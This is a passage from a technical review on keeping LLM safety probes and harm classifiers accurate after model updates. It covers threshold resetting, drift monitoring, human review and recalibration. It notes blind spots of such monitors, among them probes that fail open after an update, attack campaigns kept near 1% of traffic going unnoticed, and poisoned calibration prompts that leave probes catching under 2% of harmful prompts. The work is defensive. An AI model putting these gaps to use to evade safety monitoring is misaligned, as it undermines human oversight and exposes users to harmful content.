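where ε is the limit. With 100 unsafe examples and a limit of 10%, the monitor may miss at most nine of them. With fewer than 19 examples, it can't guarantee a limit of 5% even if it misses none. When Schirmer and colleagues tested this on solutions to mathematics problems, missed errors stayed within the limit, although strict limits caused many false alarms.

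These guarantees hold only if the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor later scores. A model update can break this condition by changing a probe's scores, and the method includes no check to alert the developer that the guarantees no longer hold.

### Live flag rates

Live traffic is plentiful and reflects what users send now, while stored prompts gradually become outdated. In the running example, with a base rate of 1%, 100,000 prompts produce about 1,740 flags, and chance typically moves that number by only about 40. A developer with that much daily traffic could therefore detect a 10% change in the flag rate within a day.

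A change in the traffic can also move the flag rate or hide a fall in the TPR, so the flag rate alone doesn't show what the update did. Gao shows that the false-alarm rate per task depends on how often false alarms in separate checks coincide, so teams that monitor agents also have to measure that rate directly.

Monitoring the whole distribution of live scores has the same problem. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the last 100 or 200 scores from four text classifiers. It detected 86.8% of the simulated changes in traffic without a false alarm on a matching stream where nothing changed. But the changed traffic was mostly harmful and the reference traffic was benign, so an alarm could mean only that more harmful prompts had arrived. The false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on more varied traffic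 unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. After an update, an alarm is a reason to investigate, but not evidence that the classifier has become less accurate.

A more targeted approach estimates how often the classifier is wrong. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that the share of traffic a classifier blocks can stay the same when harmful material gets through, because missed attacks count as ordinary passed traffic. They trained separate probes on the classifier's activations to estimate whether each "safe" or "unsafe" verdict was wrong, and counted how many verdicts looked doubtful. A sustained rise in that count triggers an alarm, and people or a stronger model then label a sample.

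Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama-Guard-3, a language model trained to classify harmful text, by gradually adding material from categories of harm that the extra probes had not seen. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. A campaign that stayed at 1% of traffic might go unnoticed. The classifier did not change during the tests, so they don't show that the monitor works after a model update. The extra probes also read activations, so they could drift for the same reasons as the probe they check. The procedure retrains them whenever the classifier is fine-tuned.

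### Human review

Human reviewers can label live traffic, but what they can measure depends on which prompts they read. Reading flagged prompts gives precision, which can improve while the probe misses more attacks, as in the Mistral chat update.

To find missed attacks, reviewers also have to read prompts the probe didn't flag. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes how hard this is for online platforms, where perhaps one unflagged item in 1,000 breaks the rules. In the running example with a 1% base rate, 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged prompts contain on average about 2.5 harmful ones before a shift that lowers every score by 1, and 6.3 after it. A sample of that size would contain six or more harmful prompts about 60% of the time after the shift, and about 5% of the time before it. If the base rate were 0.1%, reviewers would have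 to read roughly ten times as many prompts to detect the shift as reliably.

Labels may also arrive too late. Leong notes that a periodic review may find a failing safety classifier only after days or weeks. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the precision of a simulated mental health classifier fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and monitors without labels gave no reliable signal. A detector with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began. Delaying the labels by a week postponed the alarm by several steps of about 1.7 days each. Real mental health outcomes can take months or years to become known, and with delays that long the detector raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

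If the old model is still available, reviewers can save a lot of work by running both versions on the same live prompts and reading only those where the probe's decisions differ. After the downward shift in the running example, the probe drops about 1,320 of its original 1,740 flags per 100,000 prompts, and about 380 of the dropped prompts are harmful. So 29% of the prompts reviewers read would be newly missed attacks, whereas fewer than 1% of randomly chosen unflagged prompts are harmful. Because both versions run on the same prompts, a change in the base rate can't explain the difference. The comparison can't detect attacks that the probe misses on both versions, so it measures the increase in missed attacks rather than the FNR itself.

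## Resetting the threshold and its limits

When a check shows that the false-positive rate has moved, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold and leave the probe unchanged. This brings the rate back to its target but doesn't guarantee the old detection rate.

### How a re-set works

Resetting the threshold repeats the procedure that set the original one. The developer needs access to the new model's activations and a set of benign prompts, either the ones used to set the old threshold or new ones from the same kind of traffic. They then run the prompts through the new model in the format used in deployment, score them with the frozen probe, and set the new threshold T so that 1% of the prompts score at or above it.

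In the running example, suppose an update lowers every score by 1, so that benign scores follow N(−1,1) and harmful scores follow N(2,1). At the old threshold of 2.326, the probe catches only 37% of harmful prompts. Resetting T to 1.326, the cutoff for the top 1% of the new benign scores, returns the TPR to 75%. The table compares this with other changes.

| Scores that move | FPR at old T | TPR at old T | New T | TPR at new T |
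|---|---|---|---|---|
| all, down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 1.326 | 75% |
| all, up by 1 | 9% | 95% | 3.326 | 75% |
| only harmful, down by 1 | 1% | 37% | 2.326 | 37% |
| only benign, down by 1 | 0.04% | 75% | 1.326 | 95% |

Resetting the threshold does not help if only the harmful scores fall. The benign scores have not changed, so the calculation gives the same threshold and the probe still misses 63% of harmful prompts.

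Resetting the threshold after an upward shift removes the false alarms but also lowers the detection rate by 20 points. A developer who wants to keep some of the lost detections can set a higher target for the false positive rate.

### What a re-set recovers on real models

Shire and Kim tested resetting the threshold on the nine cells in the first part of their study. Resetting with stored prompts returned the average FPR on separate benign prompts to 0.98 to 1.02 times the target, and resetting with fresh prompts returned it to 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

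Those figures are averages over many random splits, but a developer re-sets the threshold only once. A single re-set from 1,000 prompts is as noisy as the original threshold, so an FPR of 0.7% or 1.3% would not be unusual. The developer can't check the result on the prompts used to set the new T, because T was chosen so that 1% of them reach it.

After the threshold was re-set to give a 1% FPR on the updated model, the TPR was between 35% and 72% in these cells. In seven of the nine, it was close to its old value or higher. The other two were the cells for the Mistral base-to-chat update. On WildGuardMix, the TPR was 71.3% before that update and 62.6% after the re-set, although AUROC had fallen by only 0.004. The new model ranked prompts slightly worse near the top of the benign scores, which re-setting the threshold can't fix.

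Shire and Kim don't report results with a reset threshold for the Mistral chat update that made the probe fail open, the case where resetting would matter most for safety. If the scores for both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the small fall in AUROC would lower TPR by about four percentage points at a 1% FPR. By that rough estimate, resetting the threshold would raise TPR from 36.5% to about 70%, compared with 73.8% before the update.

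A re-set can also backfire. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, it helped in many cases but lowered the frozen probes' accuracy in some.

### Choosing the benign prompts

A reset threshold gives the intended false positive rate (FPR) only on traffic similar to the prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for their linear probes on Dolly, with a target of 5%. Those thresholds failed on WildChat, and they also flagged between 12% and 20% of ToxicChat, another collection of real users' prompts. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, but not exactly. According to Shire and Kim's summary, *The Base Case* found a similar limit after model updates, where matching the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs restored the FPR only when the inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated.

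The developer also has to protect the benign prompts from tampering. Shire and Kim found that corrupting 1% of them could leave the probe catching fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

A probe can meet its target FPR and still miss most jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for their linear probes on ToxicChat, aiming for a 1% FPR. The probes flagged between 0.4% and 1.2% of other ToxicChat prompts, close to the target, but caught on average only 19% to 42% of jailbreaks, depending on the model.

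### Recalibrating at every release

Some teams make this kind of correction a routine part of each release. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco's AI security group for detectors that need frequent retraining because attacks keep changing. Each retraining shifts the scores, and several systems may depend on them. One might block a request at a 0.1% false positive rate, while another only raises an alert at 1%.

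Berlin's method estimates the FPR at every threshold from the new detector's benign scores, then converts raw scores to a fixed scale. On this scale, 0.3 always stands for an FPR of 1%, 0.5 for 0.1% and 0.7 for 0.01%. A system that blocks at 0.5 can keep that setting after a release, even though the corresponding raw score has changed.

The main cost is benign data. For a target FPR of p and a 95% margin of error of r times the target, Berlin gives the approximate number of benign samples as

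n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Measuring an FPR of 1% to within half its value takes 1,600 samples. Halving that margin raises the number to 6,400, and measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within half its value takes 16,000.

Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, using a logistic regression detector and about 59,700 legitimate transactions to set the scale. On 139,315 other legitimate transactions, the false positive rate was 1.02% at the 1% setting, 0.1005% at the 0.1% setting and 0.0093% at the 0.01% setting, though the last figure is based on only 13 false positives. The test used one detector and didn't retrain it, so it shows that the scale can be accurate for a single release. Keeping it accurate across releases depends on refitting it each time and on benign traffic staying much the same.

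The scale uses only benign scores, so Berlin checks detection separately by comparing candidate models' TPR at the same FPR before deciding which to release.

### Re-estimating the standardisation statistics

Another repair, which Shire and Kim call restandardisation, keeps the threshold T and updates the means m and standard deviations sd inside the probe. If fine-tuning only shifts and rescales each coordinate, measuring m and sd again on the same prompts returns every score exactly to its old value.

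The correction works only if the new prompts have the same mix of classes as the old ones. The original m came from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. In the running example, the average score over such a mix is 1.5, halfway between the class means. If the developer measures m on benign prompts alone, the correction moves the average benign score from 0 to 1.5. Every harmful score also rises by 1.5, and the FPR at the old T jumps from 1% to about 20%, even if the model hasn't changed.

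Shire and Kim's results follow this pattern. When they re-estimated the statistics on the probe's own balanced training prompts, the FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. When they used a sample of traffic that was 99% benign, the FPR was about five to ten times the target on Aegis 2.0 and 22 to 24 times on WildGuardMix. Re-estimating on this traffic was worse than making no repair in eight of the nine cells.

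The difference between the datasets probably arises because the probes separate the classes more widely on WildGuardMix, which puts the benign average further below the midpoint. Given the AUROCs measured on each dataset, the bell-curve model predicts an FPR of about nine times the target on Aegis 2.0 and 16 times on WildGuardMix, which is roughly right.

For most teams, restandardisation has little advantage over resetting the threshold. Changing m adds the same constant to every score, which is equivalent to moving T. Changing sd alters the relative weight of the coordinates and could improve the ranking, but the balanced reference requires labelled prompts from both classes, and a team that has those can refit the whole probe.

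### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

Realignment aims to reverse the update's effect on the activations. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations to approximate the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This requires either the old model or stored activations from it.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells, each a combination of model, probe task, fine-tune and layer. The ranking had fallen enough to need repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired it in every one. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, which is good evidence that the real maps had captured the effect of the update.

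Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim judged realignment by the FPR at the old threshold. They tried a ridge map and a Procrustes map on the nine cells in each part of their main study and on their nine LoRA runs. The ridge map can stretch and mix coordinates, with a penalty on large coefficients, while the Procrustes map can only shift and rotate the activations. The table gives the number of cases, out of nine, in which the FPR was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5.

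| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First part of the study | 9 | 6 |
| Second part | 9 | 4 |
| LoRA runs | 9 | 3 |

One possible reason for the ridge map's errors is that penalised regression tends to give predictions that vary less than the real values. If mapping reduced the standard deviation of the benign scores from 1 to 0.85 in the running example, the FPR would fall from 1% to 0.3% without changing the order of the scores. Shire and Kim tested what this explanation predicts and got mixed results.

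The two studies don't conflict, because they test different effects of the map. Duan's probes had lost ranking accuracy, and the maps recovered it. Shire and Kim's probes already passed Duan's AUROC criteria before realignment, so their ranking needed no repair, and they still passed afterwards. A map can restore the order of the scores while leaving them slightly shifted or squeezed, which is enough to move the FPR away from 1%. A developer therefore still has to reset T after realignment, using the mapped scores of benign prompts.

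Realignment may also be less reliable for ranking than Duan's perfect record suggests. Shire and Kim report that *Fighting the Drift* found that label-free alignment closed much of the gap between old and newly trained probes, but sometimes performed worse than the new probe or even the unaltered old one.

### When the developer needs labels

A re-set corrects the flags but not the probabilities. If reviewers use the probabilities to decide what to read first, or another system combines them with other evidence, the developer needs a separate correction. The usual one is Platt scaling, which replaces the score s with as + c before converting it to a probability:

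p = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + c)))

Logistic regression finds a and c from prompts with known labels. For the downward shift in the running example, the old probe computes its probability from 3s − 4.5, but the correct expression is now 3s − 1.5. Platt scaling should therefore keep the slope and raise the offset by 3. A prompt that scores 1.5 then gets its true probability of 95% instead of 50%.

Like other corrections of this kind, Platt scaling can't repair a ranking. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to probabilities that language models reported. Calibration error fell, and AUROC changed by at most 0.003. AUROC could change slightly because the study fitted a separate correction for each subject area and each half of the data. According to the paper, the method also needs labelled examples from the subject area where it is applied.

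A single correction may not suit all traffic. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, the same reported probability corresponded to different success rates in different languages. An update that moves scores on some topics more than others would cause the same problem across topics.

Platt scaling is also a poor substitute for resetting the threshold, because its probabilities depend on the base rate in the labelled data. In the running example, T corresponds to a probability of 92% when half of all prompts are harmful. If the developer fits Platt scaling on traffic that is 1% harmful and keeps flagging at 92%, the TPR falls to about 20%. Berlin calibrates to the FPR partly for this reason.

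If labelled prompts show that the TPR is still too low after the threshold is reset, the developer can accept more false alarms or refit the probe on the new model. Refitting makes most sense when AUROC has fallen, as it often did in Duan's fine-tuning runs. It helps little when the probe still ranks prompts as well as before. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes across 16 sets of layers, AUROC rose by a median of only 0.002. A refitted probe has new weights, which change the scale of its scores, so the developer has to use benign prompts to set its threshold again.
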